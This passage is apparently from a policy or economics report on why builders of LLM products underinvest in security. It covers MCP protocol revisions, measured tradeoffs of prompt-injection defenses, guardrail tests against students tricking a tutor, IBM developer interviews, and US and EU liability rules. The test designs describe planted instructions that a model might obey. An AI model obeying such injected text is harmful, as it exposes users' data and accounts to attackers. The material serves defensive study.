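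Changing a specification doesn't repair the servers that follow it. When a builder patches the email assistant, one fix covers all its customers, but a new version of MCP requires work on each server and on each program that connects to it. The total cost of the repair grows with the number of users, as it does in a carmaker's recall, so the economics of cheap patches no longer applies. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the July 2026 version the largest revision since launch. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) is a migration guide for builders that covers changes to authorization and to how programs and servers communicate. The maintainers also adopted a formal policy for retiring old features, so that the protocol can change without breaking what people have built.

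Zhou and colleagues suggest that these rapid changes may help explain why compliance is so uneven. They can't be the whole explanation, because about two in five remote servers still required no credentials in 2026, more than a year after the OAuth framework appeared. A builder who set up a server in 2026 could have followed the framework from the start.

One of the protocol's security problems came from a feature that made it easier to adopt. The March 2025 version recommended that servers let new programs register automatically. Desktop applications, coding tools and cloud services all need to connect to MCP servers, and registering each by hand would be slow. But automatic registration also caused the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found, which let attackers register their own addresses. The November 2025 version kept the feature mainly so that older software would still work.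 This is close to what Anderson describes, since a stricter rule at the beginning would have created more work for the developers the protocol needed to attract.

### What defenses cost the builder

A defense may make the product worse, even if the software is free. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, measured one such effect. Many defenses against prompt injection get the model to ignore suspicious text, which is a problem if the user needs that text. For example, a summary of a client's email is of little use if it leaves out instructions like "please send me last year's return."

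The researchers designed 1,168 tests to show whether a model obeyed a planted instruction, treated it as ordinary text, or ignored it. In one, the model had to list the universities named in a passage that also contained the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeyed would answer "California", one that treated the question as text would include Stanford in the list, and one that ignored it would leave Stanford out. Security is the share of tests in which the model did not obey the planted instruction, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore it.

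None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defenses did well on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. The SecAlign defense raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. In separate tests with agents, three leading commercial models had perfect security, but their fidelity ranged from 53% to 73%.

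Part of this loss is avoidable. Hermon and colleagues used SecAlign to retrain a smaller model to treat planted text as content rather than ignore it. On editing tasks, which the retraining had not included, the model ignored 16.8% of planted text, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it less than 1% of the time. But the attacks were not tailored to the defense, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

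How much text a builder should filter depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Write *F* for the cost of dropping harmless text and *H* for the cost of obeying an attack. In Hermon and colleagues' model, the system should drop a suspicious passage if the probability that it is an attack is greater than

*F*/(*F* + *H*).

Suppose that dropping a harmless passage costs $1 and obeying an attack costs everyone affected a total of $1,000. The assistant should drop any passage with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. A builder that bears only 30% of the damage, but hears every complaint about missing text, would set the threshold at about 0.33%, more than three times as high. Its product would let more attacks through but would seem better to most users.

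Defenses can also interrupt users and slow the product down. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared guardrails for a programming tutor whose students try to trick it into giving full solutions. The test had 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions.

| Guardrail | Attacks missed | Harmless questions blocked | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
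| Maiorano's own filters | 46% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard | 38% | 4% | Not compared here |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16% | About 1.5 seconds |

NeMo Guardrails stopped every attack but blocked about one in six harmless questions. Maiorano preferred to avoid false alarms, which is reasonable for a tutor, since a successful attack only gives a student an answer. A missed attack on an email assistant can do more harm. The questions were synthetic, and the sample of harmless ones was so small that a filter with no false alarms in the test could still have an actual false-alarm rate of almost 3%.

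### Interviews with 35 IBM developers

Some of the best evidence on how builders weigh these costs comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All of them built agents for users and had already tried to address the risks. Their products were most often used in customer support, information technology and corporate services.

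Before the interview, each developer chose from a list the risks that mattered for their product. In the interview, which took about an hour, they ranked five of these risks and explained their ranking. They also picked one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences, and the defenses against each. The researchers then counted how many developers raised each obstacle to reducing risks.

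| Obstacle | Developers, out of 35 | What it meant in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering costs | 22 | Safeguards made complex systems more complex and needed upkeep as attacks changed |
| Limited ownership of risks | 15 | Another team had built the risky component, or the risk seemed to be someone else's job |
| Lost performance | 12 | Restricting an agent's tools or data made it less useful |
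| Competing business priorities | 10 | Limited staff worked on other features first |
| Time pressure | 9 | Products or models changed faster than the team could evaluate safeguards |
| Running costs | 6 | Extra checks needed extra computation |
| Conflicting priorities between teams | 6 | The team that could fix a flaw had more urgent work |

More than twice as many developers mentioned engineering costs as time pressure. This is mild evidence that, at IBM at least, the race to market is not the main obstacle. But the counts measure how many people raised a subject, not how much it influenced them, and the categories overlap because a tight deadline makes any engineering cost harder to accept. Some of the time pressure also came from the pace at which models change, which would affect even a firm without rivals.

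The developers who mentioned performance described the same conflict that Hermon and colleagues measured. One said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Many of the defenses in use made agents less independent. Fifteen developers made their agents' behavior more predictable with fixed steps or answers, eight limited the tools and surroundings the agents could reach, and seven required human approval.

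The answers on ownership suggest that externalities can arise inside a company as well as between companies. One developer's agent depended on a tool that another team had built. The tool introduced a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority" for that team, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. Another developer, asked about reproducing an agent's results, said "I'm the tech guy" and left the remaining risk to the organization. IBM's shareholders bear the loss whichever team causes it, but a team with its own deadlines may not take that loss into account.

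Developers did take risks seriously when they threatened the product's success. They ranked risks by their effect on the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), user adoption (13), the severity of failures after launch (12), and legal consequences (11). One developer prioritized the risk of exposing personal data because clients always worried about it, which suggests that customers can influence a builder's priorities when they know what to ask for.

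A less expected finding is that some developers gave a risk higher priority when they did not know how to fix it, and lower priority when the fix looked easy. This might help explain why simple defenses such as logins are missing from products whose builders have worked hard on difficult problems, since a team can always put off a task it expects to take an afternoon.

Developers also faced obstacles other than money and deadlines. Thirteen said that mature defenses did not exist yet, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. Seventeen worried that defenses were inconsistent, often because the defenses themselves relied on language models. One described such a check as "another point of failure". Developers may therefore seem unwilling to pay for security partly because there are no reliable defenses to buy.

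The study is limited as evidence about underinvestment in security. The interviews covered inaccurate answers, slow responses and unpredictable behavior as well as attacks, so the 22 developers who mentioned engineering costs were not all talking about security. All the participants worked at IBM, a large company with an AI ethics board and its own AI governance tools. They had also already worked on reducing risks, so they were probably more aware of them than most builders. A ten-person firm has fewer internal teams to pass a problem to, but it can still leave the problem to a model provider or the publisher of a connector. It may also be under more pressure to launch, since it is less able than IBM to survive a late product.

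AI coding tools may make it easier to postpone security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them write code with an AI assistant. None included security requirements in the first request, even those who had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. The developers had shifted security from writing code to reviewing it, when time pressure worked against it. The study was small, did not focus on LLM applications, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. A tool that added secure defaults automatically would remove much of the problem.

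### When a better model makes a firm hold back

So far, speed and convenience have mostly worked against security. Choi uses a model to explain why a firm might instead become more cautious as AI improves. In it, a firm gets more from capable AI by giving it more access. For example, an assistant that can manage a whole inbox is worth more than one that only corrects spelling, but it can do more damage if an attacker takes control of it.

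As before, write *a* for the scale of deployment and *d* for security spending. Write *θ* for the model's capability, *μ* for how well prepared the organization is to use it, and *λ* for the severity of losses. The firm's profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*a* − *a*²/2 − [*a*/(*a* + *d*)] × *λθa* − *d*.

The first term is the benefit of using AI. The second is the cost of reorganizing work around it, which rises faster and faster as the firm uses AI more widely. The last two are the expected loss and the security spending from the earlier formula, with *λθ* in place of *L*. Capability appears in the benefit, and it also appears in the cost of a breach because Choi assumes that a more capable model gets more access.

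If *λθ* is greater than 1, the firm spends something on security. Once it has chosen the best amount, its most profitable scale of deployment is

*a* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

A more capable model leads the firm to deploy less whenever *λ* is greater than 1 and *θ* is less than *λ*. A small increase in capability raises the benefit of each unit of deployment by the same amount. If *λθ* is greater than 1, the firm spends on security, and the combined cost of losses and security rises by √(*λ*/*θ*) times that amount, which is more than the rise in benefit when *θ* is less than *λ*. If *λθ* is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on security, and a more capable model reduces deployment when *λ* is greater than 1.

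The table uses Choi's illustrative values for two industries, with *μ* = 2. The security spending follows from the earlier formula for *d*.

| Capability (*θ*) | Retail (*λ* = 0.71): deployment | Retail: security spending | Health care (*λ* = 2): deployment | Health care: security spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
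| 4 | 3.63 | 2.49 | 1.34 | 2.46 |

As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the health care firm cuts its deployment by a third and starts spending on security. Its profit falls from 1.13 to 0.50, so it would keep the older model even if the newer one were free. The retailer deploys more AI with each increase in capability. Choi set *λ* by comparing each industry's average breach cost with the overall average, which counts as 1. That scale is arbitrary, so the table illustrates how the effect works but does not show that real hospitals are in this position.

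If firms behave this way, they don't always rush. A firm that bears large losses may limit what its AI can do, or refuse an upgrade, even without a regulator's order. The firm in the model uses the AI itself, so it is more like the accountancy practice than the builder of the email assistant. But a cautious customer gives the builder a reason to offer a version with narrower access. Least privilege can even remove the conflict, because a firm will deploy more when a better model needs no more access than the old one.

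Two further points weaken the case for relying on this caution. First, Choi leaves out competition but notes that rivals could push a firm to adopt a more capable model even when, without rivals, it would do better with the old one. That would bring back the race from Anderson's argument. Second, the firm considers only its own losses, so it can hold back a great deal and still deploy far more than would be best for everyone. In Choi's financial services example, where outsiders lose as much from a breach as the firm does, the firm chooses a deployment of 1.84. A regulator who could limit deployment but not control security spending would choose 0.26.

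### Paying developers for secure code

A company that wants more secure code could reward the developers who write it. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested this with 84 students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, who worked in 14 teams. Each team built a multiplayer Android game over one semester. The reward was grade points rather than money, enough to raise a student's final mark by a full grade.

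Eight teams could earn the bonus by reducing the number of issues that security scanners found per line of code. The other six could earn it by improving their results on a general code-quality scanner. Both groups received both kinds of report, so the experiment tested the effect of the reward, not the information.

The teams with the security bonus had a median of 0.05 issues per line, compared with 0.08 for the others. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for the stage of the project and whether the code ran on the phone or on the server.

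The timing also raises doubt about the bonus's effect. The project had three stages, and students could earn the bonus only in the last two. But in the server code, the teams offered the security bonus already had about 69% fewer issues at the end of the first stage, and their lead did not grow significantly afterward. They may have been preparing for the bonus, or they may have been more careful from the start. The researchers assigned the bonus by class section, and there were only four sections, so a difference between instructors could also have produced the gap.

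Rass and colleagues also report that the average "improvement ratio" for server code was 4.91 for teams with the security bonus and 2.73 for teams without it. The paper defines this ratio as the later number of issues per line divided by the earlier one, so a higher value means the code got worse. This difference wasn't statistically significant either.

The bonus formula rewards improvement since the previous stage, so a team can earn more by starting with bad code and cleaning it up than by writing good code from the beginning. The researchers saw no obvious signs of this, but the weakness would matter more with real money involved and professional developers who had years to learn the rules. The scanners also look for known patterns in code, so tying pay to their results would encourage developers to fix ordinary weaknesses, but an email assistant that obeys strangers' instructions could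 still get a perfect score.

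## When does the law make builders pay?

A company has little reason to reward its developers for secure code if other people pay for its mistakes. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm caused to others, can give it a reason. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the builder spent far too little on security because it bore only 30% of the loss from a breach. A court that reliably made the builder pay for everyone's losses would correct this, but the builder may not be the party that should pay.

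### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make each loss fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party will then pay for precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent and accept the remaining losses.

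For the email assistant, the cheapest avoider depends on the defense:

| Defense | Cheapest avoider | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login checks | Builder | It writes the code once for all customers |
| Training the model to resist injected instructions | Model provider | Only the provider can retrain the model, and every product benefits |
| Guardrails | Builder or provider | The provider can spread the cost, but the builder knows what normal mail looks like |
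| Sandboxing and separation by design | Builder | Both depend on how the product works |
| Least privilege | Builder, then customer | The builder sets the options, and the practice decides which mailboxes to connect |
| Human approval | Builder and customer | The builder adds the step, and the practice's staff do the checking |
| Logging | Builder, then customer | The builder keeps the records, but the practice may notice an odd email first |

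The provider can reduce the number of successful prompt injections, but it doesn't know what each product can access. The builder decides whether a hijacked model exposes one message or a whole archive, so the builder is usually the cheapest avoider of a large loss, even if the provider can prevent the attack more cheaply.

When two parties can both reduce a loss, making one of them pay the whole loss leaves the other with no reason to take care. Suppose attacks through the assistant cost the practice $50,000 a year. The builder can spend $5,000 restricting the assistant's permissions, which cuts the loss by $30,000. The practice can spend $2,000 checking unusual messages, which cuts it by another $8,000.

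| Rule | Builder restricts permissions | Practice checks messages | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder pays nothing | No | Yes | $44,000 |
| Builder pays for every loss | Yes | No | $25,000 |
| Builder pays unless the practice was careless | Yes | Yes | $19,000 |

In principle, the builder and the practice could agree on the third rule themselves, much as the firms in Tsoy's model offset a shift in accident costs by adjusting their fees. The practice's clients can't bargain with the builder, so the legal rule matters most for them.

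### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Software contracts commonly limit what a seller owes through a disclaimer, which withdraws promises about the product's quality, and a liability cap, which sets the most the seller will pay. Some also include an indemnity, a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025 both capped liability, with some exceptions, at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the email assistant's builder uses a similar cap. At $100 per user per year, the practice pays $4,000 for its forty staff, so it can recover at most 2% of the cost of a $200,000 breach. If 1,000 such practices suffer the same breach, the builder owes up to $4 million. If the builder paid its model provider $50,000 that year, it can recover at most $50,000 from the provider, even if the model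 caused the breach.

Model providers have been more willing to accept copyright risk than security risk. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. This fits the cheapest-avoider test, because the provider knows what it trained the model on and the customer doesn't, but the provider knows much less about how a builder has connected the model to people's mailboxes.

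A cap can be sensible. If removing it would cost the builder an extra $1,000 a year for each practice, the price would have to rise by a quarter, and an informed customer might prefer the cheaper product. But few customers can estimate the risk they are accepting, and the clients whose tax returns are in the mailbox get no discount. Those clients never agreed to the cap, so it doesn't bind them, but they need a legal basis other than the contract for a claim.

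### The banks' new terms for agents

In autumn 2026, several large US banks used contracts to shift losses caused by agents onto their customers, some of whom had been giving agents their banking passwords. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on October 13 that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts because they were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*.

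JPMorgan also warned customers about who would pay for losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports the warning as a firm rule that customers who give an agent their credentials bear the resulting losses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026), which relies on a social media post, reports only that responsibility for misuse "could shift". The difference matters to customers because a general warning doesn't change a contract.

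Wells Fargo added a section to its contract, effective November 24, under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The section covers online, mobile and business banking. Citibank's new terms make customers responsible even when someone hacks the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

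Customers can avoid one risk more easily than anyone else, by not giving an agent a password. But they can't judge how well the agent resists attack, and the builder, who can improve it, isn't a party to the bank's contract. A customer who loses money would have to recover it from the builder, whose own terms may cap the claim at a year's subscription fees. The bank's new terms could still put pressure on builders if customers respond by avoiding agents that need a password.

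The banks can also prevent some of the harm. Mills reports that most have allowed, or are moving toward, read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money. Only the bank can offer this form of least privilege. If it bears none of the losses from agents, it has less reason to offer it quickly, although it would still want to keep its customers.

Federal law limits the effect of these terms on consumers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act caps a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers, often at $50 if they report the problem promptly, and a contract can't waive that protection. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access. It is unclear how this exception applies to a software agent, or to an attacker who has hijacked one. Anderson's comparison of cash machine fraud suggests the answer will affect how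 careful banks are. The Act doesn't protect business accounts such as the accountancy practice's.

### Negligence and strict liability

A client who has no contract with the builder can sue in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract. The usual claim is negligence, meaning that the builder failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this. A party is negligent if

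*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the probability, *P* is the reduction. For example, if a $500 login check would remove a 2% chance of a $1 million loss, leaving it out is negligent, because $500 is far less than $20,000. *L* includes the losses of outsiders.

Under strict liability, the builder pays for the harm whether or not it was careful. In the Gordon–Loeb example, both rules lead to the same security spending if courts apply them perfectly:

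| | Security spending | Builder's expected cost | Everyone's expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No liability to others | $22,500 | $144,900 | $430,700 |
| Negligence | $123,600 | $190,700 | $347,200 |
| Strict liability | $123,600 | $347,200 | $347,200 |

Under negligence, a builder that spends $123,600 on security has taken reasonable care, so it bears only its own 30% of the remaining losses. If it spends less, it may have to pay for all of them. Under strict liability, it pays for all the remaining losses however much it spends on security, so they become part of the cost of offering the product.

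Under a negligence rule, a court has to know how much care is enough. This is feasible when a login is missing but much harder when judging a prompt-injection filter. Strict liability leaves the builder to decide how much care to take. The builder knows the product better than a court does, but may also have to guess.

### Why US tort claims often fail

Courts in many states apply some version of the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. If a malfunctioning agent burned down the accountancy practice's office, the practice might recover its lost income along with the cost of the building. But a client who pays a forged bill has lost only money, so the rule would generally apply. The usual justifications are that businesses should allocate financial risks by contract, and that a single mistake could otherwise lead to unlimited claims. The first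 is weak in the client's case, because the client had no chance to contract with the builder.

*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) is one exception. Criminals had stolen data about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical center and used it to file fraudulent tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer owed the employees reasonable care in storing the data, and that the economic loss rule did not bar their claim. The email assistant's builder would have a weaker connection to the practice's clients than an employer has to its staff, so another court might not extend the duty to the builder.

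Under strict liability for defective products, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Traditionally, courts have seen a product as a physical thing and software as more like a service or information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. An assistant that forwards mail to a stranger seems closer to a defective app than to a harmful idea. But product liability generally excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help the client with the forged bill even if the court treated software as a product.

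A client may also struggle to prove which breach caused the harm. Suppose criminals could have learned the client's details from breaches at any of five firms, each equally likely to be the source. The chance that the email assistant was the source is 20%, but a civil claim normally requires showing that it was more likely than not the source. The client may therefore recover nothing from any of the five firms. The client also depends on the builder's logs for evidence, and the builder may not have kept any.

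Some victims can't sue even when the firm clearly made a mistake. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government watch list. The US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses had a concrete enough injury to claim damages. People whose email an attacker has copied but not yet misused may have similar trouble, although lower courts have ruled differently on stolen data.

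These obstacles reduce the incentive to spend on security, even if the law assigns liability to the right party. Suppose the email assistant's builder bears 30% of the loss regardless of liability, and courts make it pay the other 70% after one breach in ten. It then bears 37% of the loss on average and spends about $36,000 on security. If courts made it pay after half of all breaches, it would spend about $80,300.

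### Regulators and data protection law

A regulator can act when individual victims have too little at stake to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that causes substantial injury to consumers if they can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This is close to a legal test for underinvestment. In a 2015 case against the Wyndham hotel group, a federal appeals court confirmed that the commission could apply this test to data security. The commission alleged that hackers had stolen the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud.

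But the commission has limited resources, and it generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. A builder whose main risk is an order to improve its security has some reason to put off improving it until the order comes.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people more direct rights. It requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and lets people claim compensation for financial and other harm from an infringement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse after a breach can count as harm. It also held that a breach alone doesn't prove the security was inadequate, but that the organization in charge of the data has to prove it was appropriate.

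In the email-assistant example, the practice is probably the "controller", which decides why and how to use clients' data, and the builder is a "processor" working on its behalf. A client can claim against the builder only if the builder ignored the practice's instructions or broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as the duty to provide appropriate security. If both firms are responsible, the client can recover the full amount from either one, and the firms then have to divide the cost. The GDPR covers more of the email assistant's likely harms than US tort law does, but the victim still has to show an infringement and actual harm.

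### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The directive covers software however the maker supplies it, so the email assistant would count as a product even though customers use it over the internet. An assistant already on sale stays under the old rules until the builder substantially modifies it, for example by letting it send mail when that change was unforeseen and increases the risk.

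Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that the builder was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and a vulnerability can make a product defective. A warning label doesn't cure a defect, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the builder's liability to the victim.

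It isn't obvious how this applies to prompt injection. A builder could argue that the public can't expect an assistant to be immune to prompt injection when nobody knows how to make one that is. The injured person could reply that people do expect an assistant not to send their files to strangers, and that the builder could have limited its access. The directive excuses defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge. That defense probably wouldn't help the builder, because prompt injection has been publicly known since 2022 and the defense doesn't cover known defects that nobody can repair.

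The directive weakens the case for shipping first and securing later. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defense isn't available if the defect is a missing security update that the manufacturer could have supplied. The directive doesn't require builders to issue updates, but a builder that doesn't may have to pay for the resulting damage. If a customer negligently fails to install an available update, a court can reduce the customer's compensation.

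Connectors raise a more complicated question:

- If the builder includes a free, noncommercial connector in its product, it is liable for the connector's defects and the connector's publisher is not.
- If the builder includes a commercial component, such as a language model, and the component is defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the builder or the component's maker.
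- If the practice adds a connector that the builder merely made it possible to add, or recommended, the builder is not responsible for that connector.

The first rule gives the builder a reason to inspect free code. The last one could encourage the builder to leave customers to find their own connectors, because doing so reduces its liability. The practice is less able to inspect a connector than the builder is, so the loss would move away from the cheapest avoider.

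### Proof and contracts under the directive

Because the builder has most of the evidence, the directive also lets a court order it to disclose relevant records once an injured person has presented a plausible claim. If the builder doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered, so security rules such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could make claims easier. The builder can try to rebut either presumption.

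In technically complex cases, a person who would face excessive difficulty in proving that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, needs only to show that this is likely. The directive gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. This would help a victim who knows that the assistant caused the harm but can't explain why. It would do less for a victim whose details were in five different breaches, because if all five are equally likely, each has only a 20% chance of being the cause.

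A contract can't limit or exclude the builder's liability to the injured person, so a cap at twelve months' fees would have no effect on these claims. Contracts can still divide the cost between firms. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to seek repayment from a small firm that supplies a software component.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers only harm suffered by people, not companies, and only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately.

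The table applies these limits to harms that an email assistant, or a similar product for home users, might cause.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| A client pays a forged bill | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A client's tax return leaks | Not by itself, though the GDPR may provide a claim |
| The assistant deletes the practice's archive | No, because the data are for professional use |
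| A home user's assistant deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, if a defect caused it and the loss has a financial cost |
| A client develops a medically recognized anxiety disorder after a theft | Possibly, if a defect caused it |

The directive therefore does not cover the most likely losses from an attack on the accountancy practice. It would also have done little for the businesses affected by the Drift breach, because they are not natural persons and lost mainly confidentiality and staff time. If the directive made the builder in the Gordon–Loeb example responsible for another 5% of total losses, its share would rise from 30% to 35%. Its security spending would rise from $22,500 to about $32,300, which is still only about a quarter of the right amount.

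EU countries had until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some may be late. In September, the European Commission began proceedings against most member states for missing deadlines on several other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). A delay matters to victims because a person generally can't use an EU directive directly against a private company. Until a country adopts the new rules, its courts have to apply existing law, interpreting it in line with the directive where they can.

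### Proposals for stricter liability

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to show that a company's fault had led to a system's harmful output. It was not limited to injury and damage to property or private data, so it might have helped with financial losses where national law already allowed such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

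In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted new legislation on AI liability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which had not yet taken effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president, had also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

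The charger comparison supports a narrower point than van Sparrentak suggests. If a defective AI product starts a fire in someone's home, the new product liability rules already make its manufacturer pay. The rules leave out financial losses, breaches of privacy, and some harm during development. After AI companies' agents got into other organizations' systems, van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that covers testing. Kokalari's reply doesn't fill the gap, because a rule about how to build a system doesn't by itself compensate the person the system harms, though it may prevent some of the harm.

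US senators have introduced bills that would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish technical information. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

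### Can small builders pay?

One objection to stricter liability is that a ten-person firm can't pay for a large breach. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof", because a court can award damages but the victim can't collect them. If the email assistant's builder has $200,000 in assets and a breach costs $1 million, the builder can lose at most 20% of that. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a builder with a 20% share spends nothing on security, so even perfect strict liability would have no effect. With $500,000 in assets, it would spend about $58,100, less than half the right amount.

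A large company can avoid some liability by putting a risky product into a separate subsidiary with few assets. Insurance could help if insurers reward better security. EU countries may also set up schemes to compensate victims of insolvent manufacturers, but these would give builders a reason to improve security only if they charged careless builders more.

Lawmakers could also make the model provider share the liability. The provider has more money and can refuse to serve careless builders. But it would have to supervise thousands of products whose permissions it didn't choose, and it might respond by refusing small builders. The European Union's directive limits this burden. A component's maker is liable only if the component itself is defective, and can escape liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product. A provider would therefore have a good defense if a sound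 model caused damage only because the builder gave it too much access.

### Does liability slow useful products?

The other objection is that strict liability could keep good products off the market. The builder pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, since many customers would have paid more than the price. Suppose the email assistant is worth $400,000 to its customers before any losses, and they pay $200,000 for it. Suppose also that its only costs are security and losses, and that outsiders bear any losses the builder doesn't.

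With the right amount of security, the total expected cost is $347,200, so society gains $52,800 from the product. Under strict liability, the builder would expect to lose $147,200, so it wouldn't launch. Under negligence, the builder's expected cost is $190,700, and it would launch, expecting a profit of $9,300.

But if the assistant is worth only $300,000 to customers and its price is the same, society loses $47,200 when the builder launches it. Under a negligence rule, the builder still makes $9,300, so it launches. Strict liability would stop the launch. Which rule works better depends on how much of a product's value its builder can capture and how much harm remains after reasonable precautions.

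This objection has much less force for ordinary weaknesses, because little harm remains once the builder has fixed them. A builder facing strict liability for prompt injection might respond by removing the assistant's ability to send mail. That would benefit the practice's clients if the feature was too dangerous, but it would be a loss to the practice if it was not.

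## Could low spending on security be a sensible choice?

Every precaution has a drawback, even if the accountancy practice only loses a feature or its staff spend an hour checking mail. If the drawback outweighs the harm the precaution prevents, a builder that leaves it out is not underinvesting, however often specialists recommend it. Builders can also argue that it makes sense to wait until they know more about the attacks, and that few attacks so far have done much damage.

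### When advice costs more than the harm

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people are often right to ignore advice about passwords, suspicious links and browser warnings, because following it takes everyone's time, while only a few people would suffer an attack without it. The common explanation had been that people who ignore the advice are lazy or don't understand the danger.

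One of Herley's examples is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to collect passwords. Users are told to protect themselves by inspecting the address of every site they visit. Herley put the share of users who fell victim at 0.37% a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the damage, which averages 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Inspecting addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so following the advice would take 164 times as much time as the attacks do, even if it stopped all of them. If 180 million American adults followed it, and their time was valued at twice the minimum wage, the cost would be $15.9 billion a year. The time victims lost was worth $96 million, and the criminals stole about $60 million.

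In general, a precaution is worthwhile only if

*C* < Δ*p* × *H*,

where *C* is its cost to each person, Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of harm, and *H* is the harm to a victim. This is Learned Hand's test for negligence, with people's time included in the cost. Herley thinks security specialists get it wrong by comparing the cost with the worst case instead of the average. For phishing, the worst case is about 270 times as bad as the average.

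Human approval in the email assistant may fail the same test. If forty employees each confirm fifty emails a day at five seconds each, they spend about 690 hours a year on it. At $40 an hour, that is about $28,000. If the practice has a 1% chance each year of a breach that would cost all parties a total of $200,000, the expected loss is only $2,000. Even an approval step that stopped every attack would cost about 14 times the loss it prevented. An assistant that asked for approval only before emailing a new address would be much cheaper.

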